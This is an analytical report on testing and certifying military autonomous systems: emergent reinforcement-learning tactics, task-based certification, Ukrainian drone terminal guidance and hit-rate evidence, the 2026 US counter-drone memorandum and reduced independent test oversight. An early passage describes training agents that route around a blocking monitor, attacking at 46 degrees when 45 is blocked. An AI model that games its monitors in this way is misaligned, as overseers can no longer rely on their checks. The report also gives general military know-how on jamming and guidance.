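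People usually think of a tactic, and often write it down, before anyone flies it, but a tactic that emerges from training exists at first only as a pattern in the agent's behaviour. Somebody has to search the recordings for manoeuvres that no manual describes, and then decide whether to adopt them. CNAS warns that such tactics may improve performance but make a system harder to adopt later if developers ignore the concerns of testers and operators. A pilot who can't predict what the drone alongside will do may have to stay well away from it.

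Developers can discourage a tactic with a penalty in the reward or block it with a monitor, but neither method is fully reliable. If a monitor blocks gun attacks within 45 degrees of head-on, the next round of training may produce attacks at 46. The Pentagon's manual for operational testers does not cover reinforcement learning and offers no procedure for dealing with such workarounds. The problem may soon matter in practice, because Shield AI, which makes the Hivemind software, bought Heron Systems in 2021. The purchase does not mean that Hivemind attacks head-on or that it learned its current tactics the way Heron's agent did.

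### Clearing one task at a time

Air forces approve new pilots in stages. A student first qualifies to fly alone, then in formation, then at night, and only later leads others into combat. The Department of Defense recommends a similar approach for machines, called *task-based certification*. Testers clear the system for limited operations with specific tasks, add more as it improves, and withhold clearance for any task they do not yet trust it to do. The first few certificates for a CCA might look like this.

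| Task | Evidence | Limits on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Take off and land | Flights across the range of weights and crosswinds | Named runways, no ice |
| Fly beside a crewed fighter | Close manoeuvres, with sudden turns by the pilot and loss of the link | Daylight, one drone for each fighter |
| Search an area | Real aircraft on varied routes, including airliners | No jamming |
| Fire on an operator's order | Live launches and simulated orders that arrive late or conflict | A person confirms each target |

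Certifying each task separately is more useful to a commander than a single verdict on the whole aircraft, and it lets the Air Force use the drone for simple jobs while testing continues on the hard ones. It also makes adapted use easier to recognise, because a new task has no certificate. The Department concedes that realistic scenarios are expensive to build and that judging complex decisions is somewhat subjective.

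The main objection is that human skills generalise better. A pilot who has qualified in formation flying and in night flying can probably make a fair attempt at formation flying by night, and will be nervous enough to leave extra room. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) gives reasons to doubt that a machine would do the same. As with the undersea vehicle, testers can't safely infer how it will perform in conditions that fall between those they have tested. Ten tasks also form 90 ordered pairs, and testing each pair by day and by night, with and without a link, makes 360 cases.

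Human certificates, like the driving test, rest on many untested assumptions about the person. Tate and Sparrow point out that armies rely on screening and training to keep soldiers from firing at friendly troops. A drone's certificate for searching an area should therefore include evidence that the drone does not, for example, follow an interesting aircraft across a border.

The objection is serious but not decisive. People generalise imperfectly too, which is why pilots have to requalify when they change aircraft. AI systems have also become much more general since 2018, but testers should still measure how well a particular drone copes with new combinations. Engineers can limit the risk from poor generalisation with a monitor that prevents the aircraft from starting a task it isn't certified for. A commander in difficulty may want to override the monitor, so somebody has to decide in advance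 who is allowed to.

A software certificate can also cover more than a pilot's qualification, which applies to one person. A certificate for a CCA program could cover 500 aircraft on the same day. Thorough testing would therefore cost little per aircraft, but an examiner's mistake would affect all 500.

The certificate should name the software version it covers. A fleet that changed its software overnight would never have a valid certificate if every update cancelled it, but certificates that survived every update would soon describe software that nobody was flying. When developers change ordinary code, testers can repeat the tests of the tasks affected, plus a sample of the rest. It is much harder to tell which tasks are affected when developers retrain a neural network, so the safe course is to repeat all the tests, mostly in simulation, before the aircraft flies again.

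## Ukraine's drones: tactics and software changed in combat

Ukrainian units change their drones' tactics and software during combat, sometimes within days. Much of this work concerns the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with four propellers that carries up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and flies the drone straight into the target. The pilot has continuous control as long as the radio works, but Russian jamming often cuts the link in the last seconds, leaving the drone without an operator even if nobody planned it.

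### Why pilots needed a drone that could finish alone

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes a former Slovak officer's six months with a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. In Jajcay's records of the team's sorties, enemy jamming caused 31% to fail. Ukrainian jammers that came on without warning caused another 3% to fail, and interference from other drones at least 3%.

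Even without jamming, hills and buildings block the signal when a drone flies low. Pilots sometimes got round this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting inertia carry it the rest of the way. This was much less precise against a small target such as a doorway.

Russian units also protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study based on dozens of interviews. At an illustrative speed of 20 metres a second, a drone would need 15 seconds to cross the last 300 metres. A truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour would cover about 210 metres in that time, so a drone that kept going straight would miss it.

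One solution is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot stays in control to the end. But the cable can snag, and the drone can't easily circle or double back. Jajcay estimated that a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model. The other solution is *terminal guidance*, in which software steers the drone over the last stretch.

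### From the pilot's mark to the impact

With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot first enters a code that unlocks the targeting function, then flies the drone by hand. The screen shows the signal-to-noise ratio. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed area. Near the target, the pilot looks for it in an enlarged part of the picture and locks on. The drone then flies itself into the target, though the pilot can adjust the aim point slightly while the link lasts.

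The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a similar module for $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target in the picture while another flies the drone. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the target moves.

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) explains that simple trackers follow a patch of contrast and need no training. More advanced trackers have learned to tell types of object apart. A contrast tracker might slide from a truck onto a dark bush, while one trained to recognise trucks might jump to the wrong truck. The F-35's tracker made errors of this kind in the 2016 bomb trials, but a pilot could see them. Testers should therefore have vehicles cross paths, stop under trees and drive through smoke after the drone has lost its link to the operator.

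CSIS reports that the distance at which the software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. With a range of 300 metres, the drone may enter the jammed area before the pilot can use the software. The longer range gives the pilot another 700 metres, or 35 seconds at the same invented speed, to check the target and lock on.

### What a person still decides

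In ordinary use, a person decides whether to launch the drone, where to send it, which object to attack and when to hand over control to software, which does the rest of the steering. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former drone operator, described this division of work in August 2026, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

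A person can also call off the attack, but only while the link works. WhoWhatWhy describes a trial of The Fourth Law's system in which the operator took back control just before impact so that the target, an old Lada, could be used in the next run. If the link had been jammed, the drone would have destroyed the car. Nobody could have checked that the drone was still following the same car, or stopped it if a child had walked up to the car.

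Under the US definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous, because an operator has selected the individual target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) describes a drone with more autonomy, which an operator guides to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself. If it then attacks without further approval, it is an autonomous weapon, because the operator has chosen only the area. The expert also warned that an error while a drone flies 200 kilometres on its own could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

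Zhluktenko said that all the systems now in use keep significant human involvement, especially in choosing the target. But Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses the possibility that fully autonomous lethal systems are already appearing in combat in limited form. When CSIS published its study, Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, which made general assurances of human involvement hard to check.

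### Two cycles of adaptation

Kostiuk and colleagues trace the contest over drones' radio links from spring 2022, when Ukrainian units used commercial Mavic drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia brought in truck-mounted jammers, and by autumn Ukrainian units had added signal amplifiers and remote antennas. During 2023, both sides' jammers shrank from equipment weighing several tons to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that a soldier could carry.

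Fibre-optic drones followed in 2024. Ukraine had experimented with them since 2022 but struggled to make enough, and Russia expanded production from November 2024. Jamming had no effect on them, so defenders had to go back to physically stopping or destroying drones.

*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that terminal guidance spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range attack drones in 2026. In June, Euromaidan Press (2026) described long-range drones that navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures, then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. Jamming is less effective against such drones, so the natural countermeasure is to fool the camera with camouflage or decoys. CSIS had already reported in March 2025 that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrained their recognition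 models to keep up with both.

The longer-range drones also changed the concept of operations. From spring 2026 they attacked supply convoys in a zone stretching about 240 kilometres behind the front. Success with quadcopters against tanks near the trenches is only partial evidence for this use, because the aircraft is different and a van on a road far behind the front is more likely to be civilian than a vehicle near the trenches.

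The second cycle began with the X2, a drone that the American company Skydio had designed around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and in Ukraine in 2022 it lost its link and much of its range. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement, the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without GPS. The company also raised the maximum height for its camera-based navigation from 30 metres to 300. Tests against the original requirements could not have revealed the X2's main weakness, because those requirements were out of date.

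### Days against months

The analyst Samuel Bendett concluded that new drones and defences against them appeared on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to Trench Art's *Ukraine Penetrates The Fog Of War*. The cycle may be getting shorter, since the Modern War Institute at West Point observes that each innovation gives its owner a briefer advantage than the one before.

Individual fixes can be faster still. *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop* (Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, 2026) says that a platoon commander can send a manufacturer a 15-second video of a fault and, in ideal conditions, get a software patch or a hardware change within days. Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for incoming drones and missiles, needs about a week of recordings to learn the sound of a new type. Its engineers then update all the stations remotely.

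The 224 extra missions needed to formally retest the surveillance aircraft under jamming would take 16 weeks, which is longer than the slowest cycle Bendett reports and eight times as long as the fastest. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out more generally in *Winning by the Rules* that testing for a formal review can take longer than a company needs to develop the next version.

A force that launches 30 drones a day would fly 224 sorties in just over a week, so the number of flights is not the main obstacle. A formal test takes longer partly because testers have to arrange ranges, jammers and instruments, and then write up the results. Ukrainian units also save time because the pilot who notices a problem works close to the engineer who looks into it, who may be visiting the unit, and to a commander who can decide whether to fly the new version the next day.

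A quick patch may create a new fault, and Wood and Hamilton warn that even small changes to training data can shift a model's behaviour. Engineers could run a few hundred recorded attacks through each new version overnight to see whether it still follows the targets the old one followed. This would catch some mistakes, but it can't show how the drone would fly, because a recording doesn't change when the software steers.

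### Approval, and the invitation to foreign firms

The Ukrainian military approved 140 types and configurations of uncrewed aircraft in the first nine months of 2024, about one every two days. At that pace, officials can hardly have given each one anything like a US operational test. They have also begun to *codify* guidance modules, registering each as a standard component in line with NATO practice so that the forces can buy it in quantity.

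Approving a module by itself shows little about how it will work on a particular drone. Kostiuk and colleagues say that engineers tune these systems to specific airframes and that units cannot swap them in the field. Fitting ZIR, another Ukrainian guidance kit, to a new type of drone can take from several weeks to a month. Individual drones also vary in quality, and Jajcay found that about a quarter could not take off because of a fault.

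Some military units design their own drones. The 3rd Assault Brigade's laboratory developed Pavuk, a drone with a range of more than 50 kilometres, and a company later began to mass-produce it. In such cases, soldiers have tried the drone in combat before it enters the usual purchasing system, whereas the American practice is to test before fielding.

Ukraine opened this system to foreign companies on 17 July 2025, when the state-backed agency Brave1 launched "Test in Ukraine". Governments and firms could submit drones, naval drones, jammers and other equipment, Desmarais (2025) reported. A company sends its product, trains the users online and waits for their reports, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). Brave1 also offers range trials in near-combat conditions, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian defence-tech cluster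 Brave1 presents platform for testing foreign technologies* (2025).

Within a month, 45 foreign firms had applied, and the head of Brave1 said nobody had to wait months for a permit (Kohanets, in *Ukraine’s Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms*). United24 Media reports that dozens of companies are now running tests. A company with a permit can run the range trial itself or have Ukraine run it. Soldiers then recommend changes, and some firms receive data from the front.

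Buchatskiy and Honcharuk, who work at a Kyiv defence research centre and want more foreign firms to test in Ukraine, complain that "Tested in Ukraine" has become a vague label. Some firms have improved a product with front-line units over several rotations, while others flew a drone once in a field near Lviv and took a photograph with an officer. Buyers should ask which kind of testing a company did.

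### What the hit rates measure

None of the best-known hit rates comes from a controlled comparison of manual and assisted drones. The Christian Science Monitor carried a Ukrainian official's estimates from July 2024. Jajcay counted sorties, and CSIS asked soldiers and manufacturers. The other figures come from companies. DroneXL (2026) cites a sales pamphlet for Bumblebee, a drone from a venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results* reports a claim by The Fourth Law, the drone's maker, and a brigade commander's praise, but no test data. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* gives a figure from Shield AI's president for munitions in unnamed "real conflicts".

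| Source | Basis | Manual | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, July 2024 | Estimate and forecast | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (forecast) |
| Jajcay, 2024–25 | One team's records | 43% of sorties flown | – |
| CSIS, March 2025 | Interviews | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Bumblebee pamphlet, 2025 | Maker's claim | – | Over 70% |
| The Fourth Law | Maker's claim | – | 2 to 5 times the manual rate |
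| Shield AI, 2026 | Company data | – | 75% or more |

The measured benefit of terminal guidance depends heavily on the baseline. CSIS says that assisted drones are three to four times as likely to succeed, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% makes success 3.5 to 8 times as likely. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time by hand, and compared with them the improvement is only 1.4 to 2.7 times. Terminal guidance may therefore help most by making an average pilot nearly as useful as an expert.

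The denominator matters as much. Jajcay's 43% leaves out missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. Counting them lowers the rate to 20–30%, which implies that the team declined between 43 and 115 missions for every 100 it flew. An assisted drone might make some of those missions possible, so its hit rate per sortie could look disappointing even if it hit more targets.

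Jajcay's records also allow a rough check on the claims for assisted drones. Out of 100 sorties, 43 hit the target and exploded, about 10 hit it without exploding, and enemy jamming brought down 31. Suppose that terminal guidance had saved all 31, and that their warheads worked as often as the others (43 times out of 53). The success rate would have been

43 + 31 × 43/53 ≈ 68%.

The real gain would be smaller, because guidance can't help a drone that loses its link before the pilot has found a target. If hits count even when the warhead doesn't explode, the maximum rises to 43 + 10 + 31 = 84%. So 70–80% is believable as the share of drones that reach their targets, but harder to believe as the share that explode on target, unless guidance also prevents many ordinary misses or the drones are better made.

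Pilots' opinions vary too. One from the 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw" and worked poorly against vehicles on uneven ground, whereas CSIS says VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The software may have improved since that pilot's unit tried it, or the pilot and CSIS may have been referring to different terrain.

### Combat as a test

Many people consider combat the best test available. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk argue that front-line units evaluate equipment immediately and under harsh conditions, while slower companies test on their own ranges with their own pilots. A company can't pick an easy day in combat, as it can for a demonstration, because it doesn't control what the Russian army does. Combat also involves real jamming, tired soldiers and an enemy who looks for the weapon's weaknesses, which a range can only imitate. The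 users are ordinary soldiers, as Congress requires in American operational tests, and there are thousands of sorties to learn from.

This is a strong argument, and the failure of Skydio's X2 supports it. Combat is especially good at exposing a product that does not work at all, but much less reliable for estimating how often a product works or for finding rare and dangerous mistakes.

One reason is that the records are incomplete. An attack drone normally destroys its own log, whether it hits or misses. The pilot's video stops when the link fails, which is when the software takes over without supervision. Suppose a unit launches 100 assisted drones, confirms 60 hits and 15 misses, and never learns what happened to the other 25. If it counts only the known results, it will calculate a hit rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 85%. A second drone can film the impact,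 but a unit may not have one to spare.

Wrong targets are even harder to count. A pilot told Reuters of a 20-kilometre strike on what "appeared to be" a Russian tank, which would have been impossible without AI guidance (Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025)). It probably was a tank, but nobody could easily go and check. A report in the AI Incident Database describes another attack, in which a Bumblebee flew into the wall of a warehouse that human-piloted drones had missed. It was unclear whether the explosion harmed any Russian soldiers, though it may have forced them to move. The strike counts as a direct hit, but a hit rate does not show who was inside.

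Units also don't choose their targets to produce reliable statistics. Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit. A damaged vehicle that can't drive away is presumably easier to hit, so a high success rate against such targets is weak evidence of how well a drone would do against moving ones. But commanders sometimes insisted on flying when jamming was almost certain, which lowered the success rate.

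Much of what units learn never reaches a central record. Informal solutions fall outside existing reporting systems, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Invisible Force Multiplier* (2026). The Australian Army Research Centre says that soldiers tend to generalise from what they have seen, so two units can reach opposite conclusions about the same equipment and both be right about their own part of the front. Conditions differ between sectors, as hills affect the radio link in one sector and fibre-optic drones appeared in some sectors before others.

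Results also go out of date. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian jamming cut the accuracy of the American Excalibur guided shell from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. They warn NATO that a future war is unlikely to have the same geography, climate or countermeasures. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk agree that small FPV drones would be poorly suited to the distances of the Pacific. This matters to the United States, which plans to choose some of its own systems partly by their performance in combat.

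A unit could make its results much more useful by recording every launch and every mission it declined, along with any jamming, the type of target, the software version and whether anyone saw the impact. This would take only a few seconds per sortie, though a team under fire will sometimes have more urgent tasks.

Combat results are also easier to interpret after a range trial. In 2024, Shield AI tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers at once. Ukrainian forces then launched it from about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the battery's position for a successful rocket strike. This was only one mission, and the company's engineers were on hand to help, but the range trial had already shown that the drone could withstand jamming of known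 strength. Ukraine ordered more than 200 of the company's drones.

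## The 2026 counter-drone memorandum: who must justify approving or refusing a use

On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that requires officials to consider the harm that delay can cause when they decide on counter-drone systems. These systems include the radars and cameras that find unauthorised drones, and the jammers, lasers and interceptors that stop them. Ukrainian commanders approve new drones quickly because the harm of waiting is obvious to them, but it is easier to ignore at an American base in peacetime.

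The memorandum changes who must justify a decision when a commander wants to use counter-drone equipment in a new place. It is not a rule about autonomous weapons, since counter-drone systems often have operators. But the Pentagon office that now oversees counter-drone systems also oversees many of the military's autonomous drones and boats, so the same approach could easily spread to them.

### Why the Pentagon wanted faster approvals

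The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's January *Management Advisory* (2026) counted more than 20 policy documents on defending bases against drones, some of which contradicted each other. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the inspector general found that a large percentage of bases lacked approval to operate counter-drone systems. Each service had its own paperwork, and officials within a single service interpreted the same policy differently. A spokesman for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work, did not dispute these findings but said the task force had already begun to address them.

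A base might have a working jammer that its guards are not allowed to switch on. Hegseth responded that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, as quoted in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

### The new terms

According to ExecutiveGov, which gives the fullest account of the memorandum, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. If an official doesn't respond to a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office, so silence doesn't count as approval.

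If another service, command or federal agency has already cleared a component, configuration or use, or accepted a test result or safety measure, officials must use that documentation to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. The task force will keep a store of technical data, common hazard assessments and approved safety measures. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take about 10 days once reviewers have the information they need.

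The rule on safety reviews matters most for adapted use. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the services may not repeat a weapon's safety review when the system, its configuration and its "use case" are the same as before, unless a material change has created a new risk.

The memorandum makes it easier to get a system approved but does not change the rules for operating it. According to the announcement, existing policies on use still apply, including those under the law that lets the Department of War protect certain sites from drones, and the memorandum does not authorise anyone to compromise public safety. The Department's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* covers the rules on use, which include trained human operators and procedures specific to each base.

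Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) explains that the first version gave a deputy general counsel for the Pentagon's special portfolio programmes a role in coordinating legal support and reviews before fielding. The corrected version removes that role and requires completed legal reviews to go to the Department's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Officials must still record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

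### A second burden, on whoever refuses

Under the older practice, the applicant had to show that a system was safe enough, and an unconvinced official could refuse or wait. People would blame whoever had approved a system that later caused an accident, but probably nobody would blame an official whose delay let a hostile drone through. Officials therefore had a reason to be too cautious, as does a tester who has to accept the risk of a new use.

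The memorandum partly corrects this bias, because an official who refuses a use must now justify the refusal. The applicant must still justify approval, and even an interim approval requires tests that support a finding of low or manageable risk.

A rough calculation shows when waiting is worse than approving. Suppose that a review would take 60 days, that the chance of a damaging drone attack is 1 in 1,000 each day, that an attack would do $20 million of damage, and that the system would stop half of such attacks. The expected cost of waiting is

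60 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $20 million = $600,000.

If the worst plausible accident with the system would cost $100 million, early approval is better as long as the chance of that accident during the 60 days is below 0.6%. If the base expects to fire the system once in that time, testers would need 498 accident-free firings to show with 95% confidence that the chance is that low, unless they could rely on physics or on evidence from similar systems.

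The result depends heavily on the estimated threat. If the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the acceptable chance of an accident falls to 0.006%. The applicant will often supply this estimate and has a strong incentive to make it high. A requirement to weigh the risks of delay is sensible only if someone checks the threat estimate as carefully as the safety data.

Requiring a written reason for a refusal is probably the memorandum's best feature. An applicant can learn which test to run from a specific reason, such as "nobody has tested this within five kilometres of an airport", but learns very little from "not enough evidence". However, officials may approve weak cases to avoid the extra work and attention that a refusal brings. ExecutiveGov's account of the memorandum includes no matching duty to sign an explanation for an approval, and the explanations for refusals go to a task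 force whose job is to get these systems into use. A simple remedy would be to require a signed paragraph for either decision, stating which earlier evidence the official relied on and why it applies at the new site.

### Who decides that a change is material

Public accounts of the memorandum do not identify who decides whether a change is material. The base commander knows the site best but wants the system. The service's safety reviewers have the expertise, but they are not allowed to repeat a review unless a change is material, and they may need at least a short review to find out whether it creates a new risk. The task force can compare many bases, but it is judged largely on speed.

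The difficulty in the memorandum is mostly with the phrase "use case". If it means "shooting down small drones over a military base", many sites will count as the same use. Directive 3000.09 has a similar problem with the word "substantially".

An operator of a hypothetical interceptor drone picks out an intruder on a screen and launches the drone, which then finds and rams the intruder by itself. The Army has cleared the interceptor at a desert base, where it brought down 60 target drones without hurting anyone. A base in a large city, next to a busy airport, now asks for the same interceptor with the same software.

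Suppose that the wreckage of the two drones would injure anyone standing in about 10 square metres of ground. Over the desert base there are 10 people outdoors per square kilometre, which is a million square metres, so the chance that an interception injures someone is roughly

10 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 10,000.

At the city base, where there are 5,000 people per square kilometre, the chance that someone is hit is 1 in 20. The 60 clean interceptions in the desert are consistent with this, because nobody was there to be hit.

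Mistaken identity also becomes more common. If the software wrongly classifies 1 harmless object in 1,000 as a threat, the number of false alarms rises with the number of harmless objects that fly past.

| | Desert base | City base |
|---|---|---|
| People outdoors per square kilometre | 10 | 5,000 |
| Chance that an interception injures someone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Harmless objects detected each day | 5 | 500 |
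| False alarms | One in 200 days | One every 2 days |

False alarms of this kind can happen. The Cipher Brief reports that in February 2026 a counter-drone laser in use at Fort Bliss, Texas, hit party balloons, and the airspace around El Paso's airport closed.

The change is material because the risk to bystanders is 500 times higher. A busy official could reasonably miss this and call the use the same, since the system and its configuration are the same. Reviewers don't need to start again, because the desert trials are good evidence that the interceptor can catch a drone. A short review could cover only the three points on which the trials are weak evidence: where wreckage falls among buildings, how often the operator would approve a launch at a harmless object, and whether the interceptor would stay clear of an airliner.

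In the meantime, officials could make good use of a 60-day interim approval by letting the base use the cameras immediately but launch only over a nearby lake. If they refused launches over the parade ground, they could record the figure of 1 in 20 and say what would change their minds, such as a net that catches the intruder and lowers it by parachute.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides a partial check from outside the Pentagon. In an agreement announced on 9 November, five departments said the FAA would quickly assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems and could restrict airspace if it wanted more protection (Vincent (2026), *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). This matters because jamming can disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners. But the FAA's assessment covers aircraft and airspace,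 so somebody else would have to assess the risk to people on the parade ground. The agencies have not published the agreement.

A short screening list would help decide which changes are material. It might cover how many people are below, how near the closest airport is, what else uses the same radio frequencies, and whether an operator can still stop the system after launch. If any of these changed by more than a set amount, a limited review would follow, whatever the applicant called the use. The last item is especially important for autonomous systems. An operator who sees a school party cross the parade ground can hold fire even if the safety reviewers never considered children. Without an operator, the reviewers have to plan for such situations in advance.

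### Fewer testers outside the programmes

Reusing evidence works best if someone independent can check its quality. DOT&E has had much less capacity to do this since Hegseth cut its staff in May 2025. Its oversight list shrank too, but the number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. The workload probably grew more than this ratio suggests, because the office also lost its contractors.

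Those contractors came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which also manages the Department's raw test data. According to a 12 August letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which quotes GAO's audit, DOT&E's staff had no access to the central data for about two months. Some staff took on programmes in fields they didn't know. Military Times reports that the office particularly lacked expertise in electronic warfare, a field that includes jamming and therefore many counter-drone systems. The office also lost nearly all of its most senior civilians, whose rank had let them deal with the services' weapons buyers as equals.

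The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request would make further cuts, reducing DOT&E's proposed budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

Hegseth's stated reasons were savings and efficiency, and he ordered the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. He later gave the broader reason that the Pentagon would accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in war. This is a serious argument because new weapons take so long to arrive. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, two years longer than a similar group in 2019. A drone delivered after 12 years will probably face threats its designers did not anticipate. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* also credits the reorganisation with streamlining some of the office's processes.

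GAO notes that programmes often blame delays on problems discovered during testing. Testers usually find these problems rather than cause them. If a missile would miss its target in a test, cancelling the test would deliver the missile sooner but leave the fault uncorrected. Testers can still cause avoidable delay by starting late or repeating work, and the memorandum's rules on reusing data address that without making testers less independent.

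Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, who signed the August letter, base their case on history. The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the office in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York air-defence gun, which failed tests. They argue that operational testing had been deficient in both cases. They also object that the Pentagon has given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts.

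The lack of any confirmed case of an undetected fault is only limited reassurance, because DOT&E, the office most likely to find one, has lost most of its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors' conclusion that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of oversight. Oversight is weakest in the fast programmes often used for new drones. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts in the Pentagon's streamlined buying pathway.

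The two sides also disagree about publishing results. Terrill reports that, according to a defence official, the Pentagon removed DOT&E's reports from public view because adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses. AI does make it much easier to combine scattered details, so the concern is reasonable for future reports. It is a weaker reason to remove reports that have been public for years, because a capable adversary will already have copied them. The law requires an unclassified version, which could leave out exploitable details and still state whether a weapon passed.

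### Letting exercises and combat decide

Two days after signing the counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He argued that war was changing faster than the Pentagon's buying process. Realistic exercises and, when possible, combat will show which autonomous systems the military should expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

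In a letter of 19 October described by MeriTalk, the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "evidence will decide outcomes." Competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity and which it cuts, and the two leaders would not declare a system ready on paper. Commanders in Europe and the Pacific could choose different mixes of equipment, which is sensible because a drone that works over Polish fields may not have the range for the Philippine Sea.

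This approach would expose designs that fail outright, as combat did in Ukraine. But the best system in a competition may still not be good enough. Suppose five rival drones each have a true success rate of 60% and each flies 20 missions. The highest score will average about 73% by luck, which would lead a buyer to overestimate the winner's reliability. The competition would probably also miss rare dangerous faults. A drone that attacks the wrong target once in 500 missions has a 96% chance of completing 20 without doing so. Agincourt's evidence would be much stronger if independent testers set a minimum standard beforehand and repeated the winner's trials.

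The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) puts one manager in charge of both buying many uncrewed systems and overseeing their operational testing. The manager also sets their safety certification standards, decides when they are ready for mass production and can halt fielding. An official who refuses a counter-drone system must send the reasons to Task Force 401, which reports to the manager responsible for fielding the system. The manager's authority doesn't cover current major defence programmes.

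One powerful manager can resolve disputes that used to pass between offices for months, and it will be clear who was responsible for a bad system. But that manager will also be under pressure to show that drones are arriving, and halting them would look like the manager's own failure.

The National Law Review describes a proposed division of work in which the portfolio manager's organisation handles development testing and a joint task force for autonomous warfare handles operational testing, training and deployment. Separately, section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and operational test authority. Only the Senate's version contains this provision.

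The services' own test agencies already report to the chiefs who want the equipment, so a test authority inside a command that uses the weapons is not unusual. A new command's testers would also hear about new tactics early. The main safeguard has been that DOT&E, which is outside the services, can review the test plans and disagree with the results. Creating another internal tester while shrinking DOT&E is therefore risky. Congress could reasonably give the command its testers if it also gave DOT&E enough staff to check their work and direct access to their raw data.

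*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Project Agincourt's leaders intend to consult Congress on the command's authorities by 31 December and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. They say Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want.

### When the developer refuses

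A developer may know more than any tester about where its software fails, and can use a contract to limit what customers do with it. Such limits led to a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic would not drop its limits on using the models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. It held that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. It accepted that such weapons might eventually be needed for defence.

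The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said it had no interest in the two uses that worried Anthropic, but that a private supplier should not be able to veto military operations that the law already governs. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

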